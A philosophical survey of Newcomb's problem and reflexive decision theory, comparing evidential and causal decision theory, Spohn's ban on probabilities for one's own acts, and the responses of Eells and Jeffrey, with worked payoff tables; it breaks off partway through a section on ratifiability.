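# Newcomb's Problem and Reflexive Decision Theory: Must an Agent Model Its Own Decision to Get the Best Outcome?

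## Newcomb's problem and what counts as the best outcome

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what the results will be. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent chooses between taking one box and taking two, after a very reliable predictor has already decided whether to put money in one of the boxes based on a forecast of that choice. Agents who take one box usually get a million dollars, while those who take two usually get a thousand, even though taking the second box seems to add a thousand dollars whatever the predictor did.

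In reflexive decision theory, a later response to puzzles like Newcomb's problem, the agent models its own decision as part of the situation, with causes and effects like any other part. Whether an agent must do this to get the best outcome depends partly on what "the best outcome" means, and in Newcomb's problem the phrase has at least three meanings.

### The story and the two arguments

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast his choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if she foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all this, including that she has been right about a great many people before him. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed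 a version by Nozick in which the predictor also leaves the box empty if she expects the agent to choose by some random event, such as a coin toss.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument is for taking both boxes. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already put the million in the box or left it empty. If the million is there, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 either way. One of Gardner's readers, a physicist, wondered whether the contents might be indefinite until somebody opens the box, like the path of an electron in a two-slit experiment. Nozick replied by making the far side of the box transparent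 and having someone stare into it for a week beforehand. That does not seem to change the problem, and whatever the onlooker sees, a friend of the agent would want him to take both boxes.

This kind of reasoning does not always work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, states when such reasoning is supposed to work. The agent must be certain that he has no influence now over whether the million is there. If the million is there, he must prefer every outcome in which he takes two boxes to every outcome in which he takes one, and the same must be true if it is not there. The agent in front of the boxes meets all these conditions,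 but the student does not meet the first.

The argument for one box starts from the predictor's record. Let r be her accuracy, and suppose that she is equally accurate about both sorts of people. A one-boxer gets the million when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, so one-boxers win on average

r × 1,000,000.

A two-boxer always has the thousand, and gets the million on top of it only when she is wrong, so two-boxers win on average

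(1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

The two averages are equal when 2,000,000 × r = 1,001,000, which gives r = 0.5005. Above that accuracy one-boxers do better.

| Accuracy r | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

So the predictor does not need to be anything like infallible. She needs to be very slightly better than a coin. (The exact figure assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. If it isn't, the break-even point moves.)

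Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and thought it settled the problem. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking two. Most of the rest thought the conditions were impossible or contradictory, and five recommended some form of cheating. Professional philosophers lean the other way. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of them chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

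Hardly any of the two-boxers who wrote to Gardner tried to explain what was wrong with the one-boxers' calculation, but the economist William Bamberger did. He argued that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when they should compare the payoffs available to a single person. Nozick agreed that this was where to look for the mistake, but the objection doesn't settle what probability that person should use.

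### Two theories of what an act is worth

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by how good an outcome one should expect, given that one performs it. For an act A and possible states of the world S, with u for how much the agent values a result, the formula is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S).

P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. Using this probability with r = 0.9, Huttegger (2023) calculates in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that V is 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

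In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis gives the condition under which EDT recommends one-boxing, without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. The probability of the million must be more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. EDT's recommendation depends on this difference, not on the predictor's overall accuracy. If 90% of people in a town one-box, a predictor who forecasts one-boxing for everybody will be right 90% of the time. But the million is then certain whatever one does, so EDT says to take both boxes.

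Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it can be expected to cause. An early formula for it is in Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter of May 1972. Stalnaker replaces P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional: if I were to do A, then S would come about. A version that Lewis later proposed, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Stalnaker's, is easier to calculate with:

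U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K).

Each K is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what he does now. His act doesn't influence which K is true, so the probability used for each K is not conditional on the act.

In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses that matter, "the million is there regardless" and "the box is empty regardless". If the agent gives the million a probability p, then

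U(one box) = 1,000,000 × p
U(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every p, so CDT's calculation reproduces the dominance argument. Neither line contains r. A causal theorist can therefore accept the predictor's record and agree that one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, but still deny that this evidence bears on what to do.

Elga describes the two theories as versions of one rule that differ in a single part. Both value an act by the value the agent expects when she supposes that she performs it. Under EDT, she supposes this as if she had just learned it, so her opinion of the past can change. Under CDT, she supposes the act as a change made in the present that leaves everything outside her influence as it was.

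### The smoking gene

Causal theorists usually defend setting aside such strong evidence with a different case, named after the statistician R. A. Fisher. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers then get cancer more often than other people do because smoking and cancer have a common cause, meaning that the gene influences both and neither influences the other. Should someone who knows all this, and would enjoy a cigarette, abstain?

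Made-up numbers show the similarity to the boxes. Suppose the pleasure of smoking has a value of 1,000 and cancer has a value of −1,000,000. Suppose also that the gene always leads to cancer, and that the probability that he has it is 0.9 if he smokes and 0.1 if he abstains. Then V(smoke) = 1,000 − 900,000 = −899,000 and V(abstain) = −100,000, so under EDT, with the formula applied in this direct way, he should abstain. But abstaining doesn't change whether he has the gene, so it only deprives him of the pleasure of smoking.

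Most people who consider the smoking case think the agent should smoke. Nozick's own version concerns a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a fatal gene that also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would like to be an academic, but he chooses professional baseball because that choice would be a sign that the other man was his father. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild" and expects everyone to agree. Stalnaker says that "only an ostrich" would count the evidence an act provides as a reason to do it. Lewis (1988) says in *Causal decision theory* that EDT commends an "irrational policy of managing the news" about things outside one's control.

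Causal theorists distrust mere correlation because P(S | A) does not show why an act and a state are correlated. Studying is correlated with passing because it helps people pass, whereas smoking, in the story, is correlated with cancer but does not cause it. A formula that treats the two cases alike will eventually lead people to give up things they value to avoid harmless acts.

Nozick argued that the lesson carries over to the boxes, but he called his explanation only an attempt and had hoped that somebody else would find a solution. He held that anyone who argues from a clear case to a hard one must also explain why the hard one is less clear, without bringing in a reason to decide the two cases differently. He pointed out that one-boxers have the same duty when he replied to a reader who had called the problem "isomorphic" with one where the agent moves first and in the open. At least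 one difference between the smoking case and Newcomb's problem might matter. The gene affects a person's desires regardless of how he reasons about smoking, while a good predictor presumably succeeds by tracking how people like the agent make up their minds.

### Three meanings of maximising

Much of the disagreement persists because "maximise the outcome" can mean different things. One reader suggested to Gardner that the one-boxer maximises expectation and the two-boxer maximises the correctness of the decision. Nozick objected that this doesn't explain why the correct decision isn't the one with the greatest expectation. Still, the reader was right that people were measuring different quantities.

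The best act can mean the one that pays most given what is already in the box. That act is two-boxing, which yields exactly $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The best act can also mean the one with the highest expected payoff when the act itself counts as evidence of what is in the box. If the predictor's reliability is r = 0.99, that act is one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $990,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing.

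He may also be asking which policy is best to have, a policy being a standing rule or disposition that fixes what the agent does. Suppose that the agent adopts his policy before the predictor examines him, that he will stick to it, and that she detects it 99 times in 100. A one-boxing policy again yields $990,000 on average and a two-boxing policy $11,000, but here a causal theorist can accept the figures, because the policy influences what she puts in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia grants on behalf of CDT that cultivating a disposition to one-box can be rational even if one-boxing, when the time comes, is not. On this view, a two-boxer may have prepared badly for the problem and still be right to take both boxes once he faces it.

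Some of Gardner's correspondents had noticed that the timing of the prediction matters. They would take both boxes if the prediction had already been made before they heard of the problem. If the predictor was still watching them think, they would try hard to settle on one box, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that these few underestimated the predictor. A plan to settle on one box and then switch is also a policy, and a good predictor will foresee the switch.

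Choosing the best policy and choosing the act with the highest expected value given that act are different standards, though both lead to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They lead to different choices in the smoking gene case, provided one values a policy by what adopting it causes.

| | Best act given what is already there | Best expectation given the act | Best policy to have |
|---|---|---|---|
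| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking gene | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |

Each column gives a different pair of answers. A person can therefore consistently think that one-boxers have a point and that giving up harmless cigarettes is silly, perhaps because he cares about policies.

None of the three standards picks out the largest possible payoff, $1,001,000. Only a two-boxer whom the predictor has misjudged receives it, which at r = 0.99 means one two-boxer in a hundred, so nobody can count on it against a good predictor. The target worth discussing is the near-maximal outcome of about $1,000,000, which is 99.9% of the largest payoff. Calling this a good result does not establish that one-boxing is rational. Two-boxers also value the million dollars, but they dispute whether it was available to them when they chose.

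### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis took his title from this taunt. One-boxers end up with millions and two-boxers with thousands, and bad luck doesn't explain the difference, since everyone could foresee it.

Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was borrowing from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published the first full account of CDT in 1978 and concluded that irrational people will do well if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays generously for predicted irrationality. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since their choice does not cause the money to be there.

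The reply is stronger than it first sounds, because the taunt compares a one-boxer who faces a full box with a two-boxer who faces an empty one, and the two had different opportunities. If the box had the same contents for both, the two-boxer would leave with a thousand dollars more. Stalnaker adds that someone who has just taken both boxes should happily bet that the million is not there, but still has no reason to wish he had chosen otherwise. A different choice would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not what was in the box.

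But Lewis called the result a standoff. He concluded that one-boxers do not have to accept that a predictor can enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that she will now fill the box only for people who make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxers get the million. The agent knows this, so one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff and is rational according to EDT after all. The same reasoning applies if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If EDT ranks the two acts equally, nobody gets the million, so two-boxing is better by the thousand and the acts are not equal. The announcement is contradictory in every case. Nobody can foreseeably make people rich for violating EDT, because foreseeing the riches is enough to make the act rational by EDT's standard. One-boxers can therefore go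 on treating foreseeable poverty as a mark of irrationality, and two-boxers can go on denying that it is one.

Later writers have mostly made small changes to this position. *Richness and rationality* argues that the taunt does not resolve the debate. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) presents an argument between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, in which the two-boxer finally claims that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they have. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean that a two-boxer adds a thousand dollars to whatever he finds, while a one-boxer finds a great deal and adds nothing.

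Wolfgang Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted Lewis's sort of answer, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he says that answer now strikes him as "self-pitying". Without adopting EDT, he claims that CDT itself recommends taking one box once the model includes the agent's decision as a cause. If he is right, the standoff rests on a model that omits this cause.

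His claim raises two questions about reflexive treatments, meaning models in which the agent reasons about his own decision, the procedure behind it, or his probabilities for his own acts. Is a reflexive treatment sufficient for getting the million, or can an agent model his own decision carefully and still take both boxes? And is it necessary, or can an agent who never thinks about his own deciding get the million just as reliably?

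## What makes a model of a decision reflexive

Most decision models describe the world the agent acts on and leave out the agent. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs opinions about the weather and about how much he minds getting wet, but not about whether he will carry it. *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls a decision theory reflexive if it can use information about the agent's own future decisions in making those decisions. Many different theories could have this property, though some philosophers think that none can.

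### Three grades of reflexiveness

At the lowest grade, the agent has act credences, meaning probabilities for the acts he is still deliberating about. Suppose that he stands in front of Newcomb's boxes and thinks he is 70% likely to take one. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both sorts of people, the probability that the million is there should be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Under CDT, taking one box is then worth $660,000 and taking two is worth $661,000. If he had thought himself only 20% likely to take one box, the values would have been $260,000 and $261,000. Changing this probability shifts both values by the same amount, so taking two boxes is always worth $1,000 more. An agent can therefore be reflexive in this sense and still take both boxes.

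At the middle grade, the model includes the decision as a variable with its own causes and effects. This decision node represents the mental state (beliefs, desires and the resulting intention) that causes the act. It is distinct from the act, since a person can decide to take one box and then fumble. An agent who models himself this way might reason that the predictor can't have seen his hand move, because it hasn't moved yet, so she must have examined the state of mind that will move it, or something that shaped that state of mind. Spohn's argument for one-boxing uses a model of this grade.

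At the highest grade, the model contains the agent's whole decision procedure, the rule that takes him from beliefs and desires to an act. Suppose that the agent is a computer program and that the predictor ran a copy of it yesterday on a description of the boxes. He can ask what would follow if this program returned "one box", knowing that it returned the same answer yesterday. The LessWrong post counts functional decision theory, in which agents reason roughly like this, as reflexive. (A model that describes the reasoning now using it can also run into contradictions.)

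The grades are not independent. If the agent is sure that he will do whatever he decides, and he thinks it 70% likely that he will decide on one box, then he also has an act credence of 70% that he will take one box. Forbidding act credences therefore causes problems for decision nodes too, at least for those with probabilities.

### The no-probabilities-for-acts principle

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that an adequate decision model must not contain any subjective probabilities for acts, explicitly or implicitly, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. He thought that almost everyone already followed this principle and found it too obvious to mention. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

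Spohn uses "act" to mean something that is completely under the agent's control within the model. Walking across town can be an act in a model that leaves out everything that might stop the agent, but not in one that includes each step of the walk, because the agent can then be unsure of arriving.

People seem to assign probabilities to their own acts. Spohn's example is "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter". He takes this to mean that the speaker is unlikely to face a situation in which wearing shorts would be the best choice, because it probably won't be warmer than 20°C and nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to wear them. The remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to wear shorts.

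The prohibition spreads to events that depend on the act. If the agent has a probability for the million, and different probabilities for it given each choice, anyone can work out his act credence:

P(one box) = [P(million) − P(million | two boxes)] / [P(million | one box) − P(million | two boxes)].

With the numbers above, this is (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7. An agent who obeys the principle and treats his choice as evidence about the box therefore cannot have an unconditional probability for the million.

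### Are act credences idle?

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent doesn't need probabilities for his own acts in order to decide. The agent considers what each act would lead to and how much he would like the results, then chooses the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may". The formulas for CDT and EDT support him, since neither contains the probability of the act. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, the text of a later talk, Spohn says parsimony was always his main point. Once the agent has ranked his options, he can easily predict that he will take the best one, but this prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it.

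This argument shows at most that agents don't use their act credences when they choose. People have many opinions that they don't use in a given choice, and nobody thinks those opinions must vanish while they choose. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), asks what would make act credences vanish during deliberation. Yesterday the agent may have had good evidence that he was 70% likely to take one box. He still remembers that evidence today, and starting to deliberate has not refuted it. If the prediction does no harm, the part of the mind that chooses doesn't need to be sealed off from the part that predicts.

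Rabinowicz also thinks that act credences can be useful. An agent needn't think about an option that looks unattractive if he is very unlikely to choose it anyway. Act credences may also explain why some people keep changing their minds as they deliberate. Spohn replied privately that these uses make decision theory a theory of how deliberation unfolds, which he considers an entirely different subject. That seems a fair defence of leaving act credences out of a theory that ranks options, but it isn't a reason to think that a deliberating person has none.

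The decision theorist James Joyce agrees with Spohn about the ranking. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes him as saying that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But Joyce wants a theory that also explains how decisions produce acts. On his account, a free agent is certain that she will do what she decides to do. So if she has probabilities for her decisions, she also has probabilities for her acts, and Joyce concludes that deliberation "mandates" prediction.

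Liu and Price point out that this depends on her having probabilities for her decisions. She could be certain that she will take one box if she decides to, yet have no opinion about how likely she is to decide to. Joyce includes these probabilities mainly because he thinks an intention partly consists of a self-fulfilling belief about what one will decide. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that she will decide on it, and her confidence is itself evidence that she will.

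### Are they impossible?

Spohn also has an argument that would show something stronger if it worked. Decision theorists commonly measure a person's probability for an event by the bets he will accept on it. Suppose a man thinks rain is 70% likely. He should pay $3,000 for a bet that returns $4,500 if it rains, for an expected gain of $150. He should also pay $600 for a bet that returns $900, for an expected gain of $30. If he thought rain was only 60% likely, he should refuse both bets. The price of each bet is two thirds of the payout, so whether he should accept depends only on whether he thinks the probability of rain is above or below two thirds.

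Suppose a convinced two-boxer is offered the same two bets, on the proposition that he will take one box. He thinks that taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so he will switch to taking one box only if the bets give him a net gain of more than $1,000.

| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Net gain if he takes one box | His best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $4,500 | 2/3 | $1,500 | Accept the bet and take one box |
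| $600 | $900 | 2/3 | $300 | Refuse the bet and take both boxes |

He gives opposite answers at the same odds. His answer depends on how much he stands to gain, because he can make the proposition true if it pays him to. We can infer from his bets how much he prefers two boxes to one, but not how likely he thinks he is to take either. If having a probability just means being ready to bet at certain odds, he has no probability for his own act.

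Rabinowicz, who reconstructed the argument with smaller numbers, found a gap in it. The two-boxer should accept the larger bet only if he is certain that he will then take one box. If he thinks he might take both out of habit, he risks losing $3,000. But that certainty is an act credence of 1, and Spohn says the two-boxer can't have act credences.

Even if the two-boxer only thinks it likely that he would follow through, offering him the bet makes him more likely to take one box, so the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. But the same is true of a bet on what he will do next year, and most people on both sides want to say that he can predict that. Rabinowicz avoids this problem by imagining a bet that the agent forgets as soon as he accepts it. A forgotten bet would not give him a motive next year, so it could measure his credence now. This solution doesn't work if he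 must choose the bet and the boxes at the same moment, because he has no time to forget.

Rabinowicz therefore accepts that nobody has betting odds for the acts he is currently choosing between, but he denies that this leaves the acts without probabilities. A probability measures how strongly someone believes something. Betting is only one way to find that out, and it fails when the offer of a bet interferes with the belief. He also describes an arrangement that might work in principle, in which the agent commits to a bet with no idea whether he will have to buy it or sell it. If the bet pays $100 and his credence is 0.7, he expects to break even on either side at a price of $70. At any other price he expects to lose on one side; at $60, for example, he would expect to lose $10 if he had to sell. An agent who judges the commitment by its worse side will therefore accept only at $70. This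 depends on a controversial rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Rabinowicz admits that people hardly ever have so little idea which side they will take.

Levi's argument considers an act together with a bet on performing it. A convinced two-boxer would be willing to take both boxes and bet $500 on doing so, even if winning only returned his $500. Levi infers that the two-boxer's probability for taking both boxes, if he has one, must be 1, and that his probability for one-boxing must be 0. Levi also holds that an act someone is certain he won't perform is not an option for him. It would follow that people only ever have rational options, so no one could use a theory of rational choice to identify one of his options as a mistake. To avoid this, Levi does without probabilities for the agent's own acts.

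But someone can be willing to accept a bet as part of a package without being willing to accept it alone. Rabinowicz gives the example of a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle who is ready to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but who would not want to accelerate if he weren't sure that he would swerve. Likewise, the two-boxer's willingness to make a pointless bet while taking both boxes doesn't show what he would stake on the bet alone. Levi defended the thesis again in his reply to Rabinowicz, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

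Liu and Price explain why the betting argument convinces some people but not others. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who pioneered measuring belief by choices in the 1920s, defined a credence by the gambles a person would accept. By that definition, present act credences are impossible, because a gamble on "I accept this offer" just adds a fixed prize to accepting the offer. But the definition is easy to widen. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone estimates what he is about to do from his past purchases and dinner reservations. If we count the phone's estimates as his whenever he has none of his own, he has act credences.

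Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce calls an unfinished intention a belief, but Ramsey and Levi don't. Both sides agree that a deliberating agent may set aside the evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price trace this to a familiar feature of talking about oneself. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I think about the weather, not about my beliefs. Similarly, if someone asks what I am going to do, I think about what would be best to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that a decision, like a prediction, gives a person a view of his future, but that this view rests on his reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely.

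In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2016) rejects the arguments against act credences from agency, betting and decision theory. He warns that giving up act credences would also mean giving up the conditional probabilities that EDT needs. The usual definition of the probability of S given A divides P(S and A) by P(A), so it can't be applied if a deliberating agent has no P(A). Rabinowicz thinks this problem is manageable if the agent can have some probabilities and not others, provided that the gaps could be filled in consistently.

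Hájek also asks why an agent cannot take the same view of himself that a bookmaker takes. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies with the case of a woman who has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions and is thinking of training for a marathon. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running as on the running of someone who has a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. But if she regards the two cases alike, she treats something that is up to her as though it weren't. Vavova concludes only that deliberation "complicates" prediction, because she thinks the 30% is still useful to the woman, for example as a reason to arrange some support. Training for a marathon takes months of further choices, however, so the case is less relevant to someone who is about to reach for a box.

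None of these arguments shows that a deliberating agent cannot have act credences, unless we assume that credences are dispositions to bet or choose. The argument from idleness is much harder to resist. The lowest grade of reflexiveness therefore seems permissible, but it doesn't help the agent get the million.

### How uncaused acts lead to two boxes

The dispute matters to Newcomb's problem mainly because Spohn draws a conclusion about causes from his position. He argues that if the act now at issue has no probability in the agent's model, it has no causes there either.

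He relies on the theory of causal Bayes nets. These are graphs with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a probability given its direct causes. If the agent drew an arrow from his character to his choice, he would need a probability of one-boxing for each character he might have. Combined with the probabilities of those characters, these would give him an act credence, which the principle forbids. So the agent's model cannot have any arrows into the action node, the variable for what he does.

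In a graph of this sort, a variable without causes is independent of everything it does not cause. Taking one box does not cause the million to be there, so the probability of the million is the same whichever choice the agent makes. Even EDT's formula then gives the same answer as CDT's: taking both boxes is better by $1,000, however accurate the predictor is.

An observer would draw arrows from the agent's state of mind to his act and to the prediction, because this common cause explains why the two match. The agent gets his own model by truncation, which means deleting the arrows into the action node. He still knows the predictor's track record and can accept everything in the observer's graph, but he leaves those arrows out of the model he uses to choose.

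The principle about probabilities does not lead to two-boxing by itself. Spohn's preferred model in 1977 came from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn and contained only probabilities of consequences given acts. An agent could use such a model to assign the million a probability of 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, without assigning any probability to the choice itself. One-boxing would then have a much higher expected utility, as it does under EDT. To rule this out, Spohn needs the further claim that any correlation in the agent's model must have a causal explanation in that model. The argument from idleness does not support that claim, because P(one box) is idle in the calculation but the difference between 0.9 and 0.1 determines the result.

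Two-boxing doesn't depend on the principle either, since the agent who thought he was 70% likely to take one box also did better by CDT's standard if he took two. A one-boxer who wants to accept Spohn's causal reasoning needs something on the agent's side, other than the act, that can influence the prediction, and a decision node might be able to do this.

### Spohn's restriction and his own reflexive theory

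The LessWrong post sorts writers on reflexiveness into three groups. Some think they have a solution, and they tend to regard one another as crazy. Others know they have none. Andy Egan, for example, published counterexamples to both CDT and EDT in 2007 and called for a better theory. The rest deny that any reflexive theory is possible. The post's examples are Itzhak Gilboa, Spohn, and Marion Ledwig, who held that the no-probabilities-for-acts principle makes one-boxing wrong. After a commenter pointed out that Spohn had since argued for one-boxing, the post was updated to say so.

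Spohn fits badly because the classification equates rejecting act credences with rejecting every kind of reflexiveness. It also leads the author to the overly strong claim that nobody who accepts the principle can handle dealings with people who are assessing him in turn, as in diplomacy. Rabinowicz explains that a player in a game need not predict his own choice to believe that the others expect him to be rational.

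In his talk, Spohn keeps the principle and also recommends a reflexive theory. He can do both because he applies the principle only to acts "presently at issue". An agent can predict his future acts by predicting the situations he will be in and what he will then believe and want. When one of those situations arrives, the act becomes the one at issue, and the model no longer assigns it a probability. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn seemed open in 1978 to extending the principle to future acts but had limited it to present ones by 1999.

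The talk is mainly about free will. Spohn thinks that an agent correctly regards his present act as uncaused, while an observer correctly regards it as caused, even as physically determined. He argues that the observer needs the agent's point of view too, in reply to the possible objection that the agent has only a truncated copy of the observer's complete picture. People often do what they rationally should, so a psychologist cannot fully explain their behaviour without some theory of what they rationally should do. Working out such a theory means reasoning about what to do.

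This explains how people can be free to do what they want, but not whether they are free to want it. Here Spohn introduces what he calls reflexive decision theory, in which the agent reflects on his own attitudes. His examples are changes in taste, such as becoming bored or growing addicted. Economists usually assume that a person predicts what he will want later and, among the plans he will actually carry out, picks the one he now likes best. Spohn objects that people also welcome some of these changes and resist others. Someone might cultivate a taste for good wine but take care never to start on another drug. Spohn says he has worked out a decision rule for agents who evaluate their future states of mind in this way, though he presents it as a proposal that others may dispute.

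The same reasoning could apply to someone who hears about Newcomb's boxes before the predictor examines him. His choice is still a future act, so he can give it a probability and causes. He can also ask which state of mind he would like to bring to the boxes, since the predictor will base her prediction on it. Once he is in front of the boxes, though, his choice is the act he is deciding on and has no causes in his model, so he is back in the position that led to two-boxing.

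## Reflexive causal reasoning that takes both boxes

An agent who leaves his own decision out of his causal model takes both boxes. Several philosophers have put the decision back in, each in a different way, and their agents still take both. Ellery Eells gave the decision a place in the causal graph. Richard Jeffrey had the agent ask how an act would look once he had decided on it. Brian Skyrms let the agent's credences about his own acts affect what he thinks those acts are worth.

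### A common cause that works through the decision

In a 1982 book, Eells asked why the predictions match the choices. The choice comes too late to cause the prediction, and the prediction doesn't cause the choice, because the agent never learns what was predicted. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had held that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. So the prediction and the choice must have one, even if nobody knows what it is. It could be a gene, an upbringing or a habit of thought.

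Spohn sets out how Eells gets from this to two boxes. The agent's decision state, which the decision node stands for, is a complete cause of what he does. The hidden cause can therefore affect his act only by affecting his decision state. The graph has five arrows:

- hidden cause → prediction
- hidden cause → decision state
- decision state → act
- act → payoff
- prediction → payoff

The act and the prediction are correlated because they share a hidden cause, which influences the act only through the agent's decision state. Holding the decision state fixed "screens off" the act from the prediction, meaning that it removes the correlation, because the act then provides no further information about the hidden cause. The agent can hold his decision state fixed because he is aware of it. By the time he reaches for a box, he already knows everything he could have learned from his act about the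 box's contents.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people face the boxes and half have a certain gene. The predictor tests for the gene and gives the million to everyone who has it. Nine in ten carriers reach a decision state that favours taking one box, but only one in ten of the others do. One person in ten, with or without the gene, acts against his decision state at the last moment.

| | One-boxers who get the million | Two-boxers who get the million |
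|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 410 of 500 (82%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| People whose state favours one box | 405 of 450 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| People whose state favours two boxes | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |

According to EDT, someone who knows only the first row should value one box at $820,000 and two boxes at $181,000. But if he also knows that his own state favours one box, the second row applies to him, and the values are $900,000 and $901,000. If his state favours two boxes, the values are $100,000 and $101,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both cases.

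These are EDT's values, and philosophers have classified Eells's theory as a version of EDT, although it still relies mainly on the causal graph to explain why the act is no longer evidence. The same argument answers the smoking gene objection to EDT. A smoker who notices his craving already has evidence that he carries the gene, so lighting a cigarette gives him no more. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", because the craving is like a tickle that the smoker can feel before he acts.

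The argument depends on what the agent can know about his decision state before he has finished deciding. If the state includes his final intention, he learns the state too late to use it in deciding. If it includes only his beliefs and desires, two people in the same state might still reason differently about the boxes, and a good predictor might be able to tell them apart. The act would then be evidence about the prediction even for someone who knew his own beliefs and desires perfectly. The table also depends on some people acting against their decision state. If nobody did, the groups of 50 would be empty, and the table would have no frequencies for the act that the agent's state doesn't favour.

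Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rules out this kind of screening off by definition. One of his conditions for a Newcomb problem is that nothing the agent knows while he deliberates, including an initial inclination towards one box, should affect how likely he thinks it is that the predictor is right, given either choice. By this standard, Eells's agent is no longer facing Newcomb's problem once he finds that his state favours one box, because he then thinks the predictor is 90% likely to be right about him if he takes one box and 10% likely if he takes two.

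Neal defends two-boxing in ordinary cases on causal grounds, so he doesn't need screening off. But a one-boxer can use his condition too. If self-knowledge screens off the gene in the smoking case but doesn't screen off the prediction in Newcomb's problem, then EDT recommends smoking and taking one box, which is the pair of answers many people want.

### Jeffrey's test for a decision

Jeffrey set out EDT in 1965, and in the second edition of his book, in 1983, he added a test that a rational choice should pass. An agent who decides on an act learns what he has decided, and this may be evidence about the state of the world. He should therefore check that the act would still look best to him once he had this evidence. If it would, the act is ratifiable.

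*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a causal version of the test. The agent starts from the beliefs he would have if he knew he was going to choose a certain act. He then uses CDT to compare all his options under those beliefs. The act is ratifiable if no other option does better.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent assumes he has decided on one box, he should give the million a probability of 0.99. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. If he assumes he has decided on both boxes, he should give the million a probability of 0.01.

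| Supposed decision | Probability of the million | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

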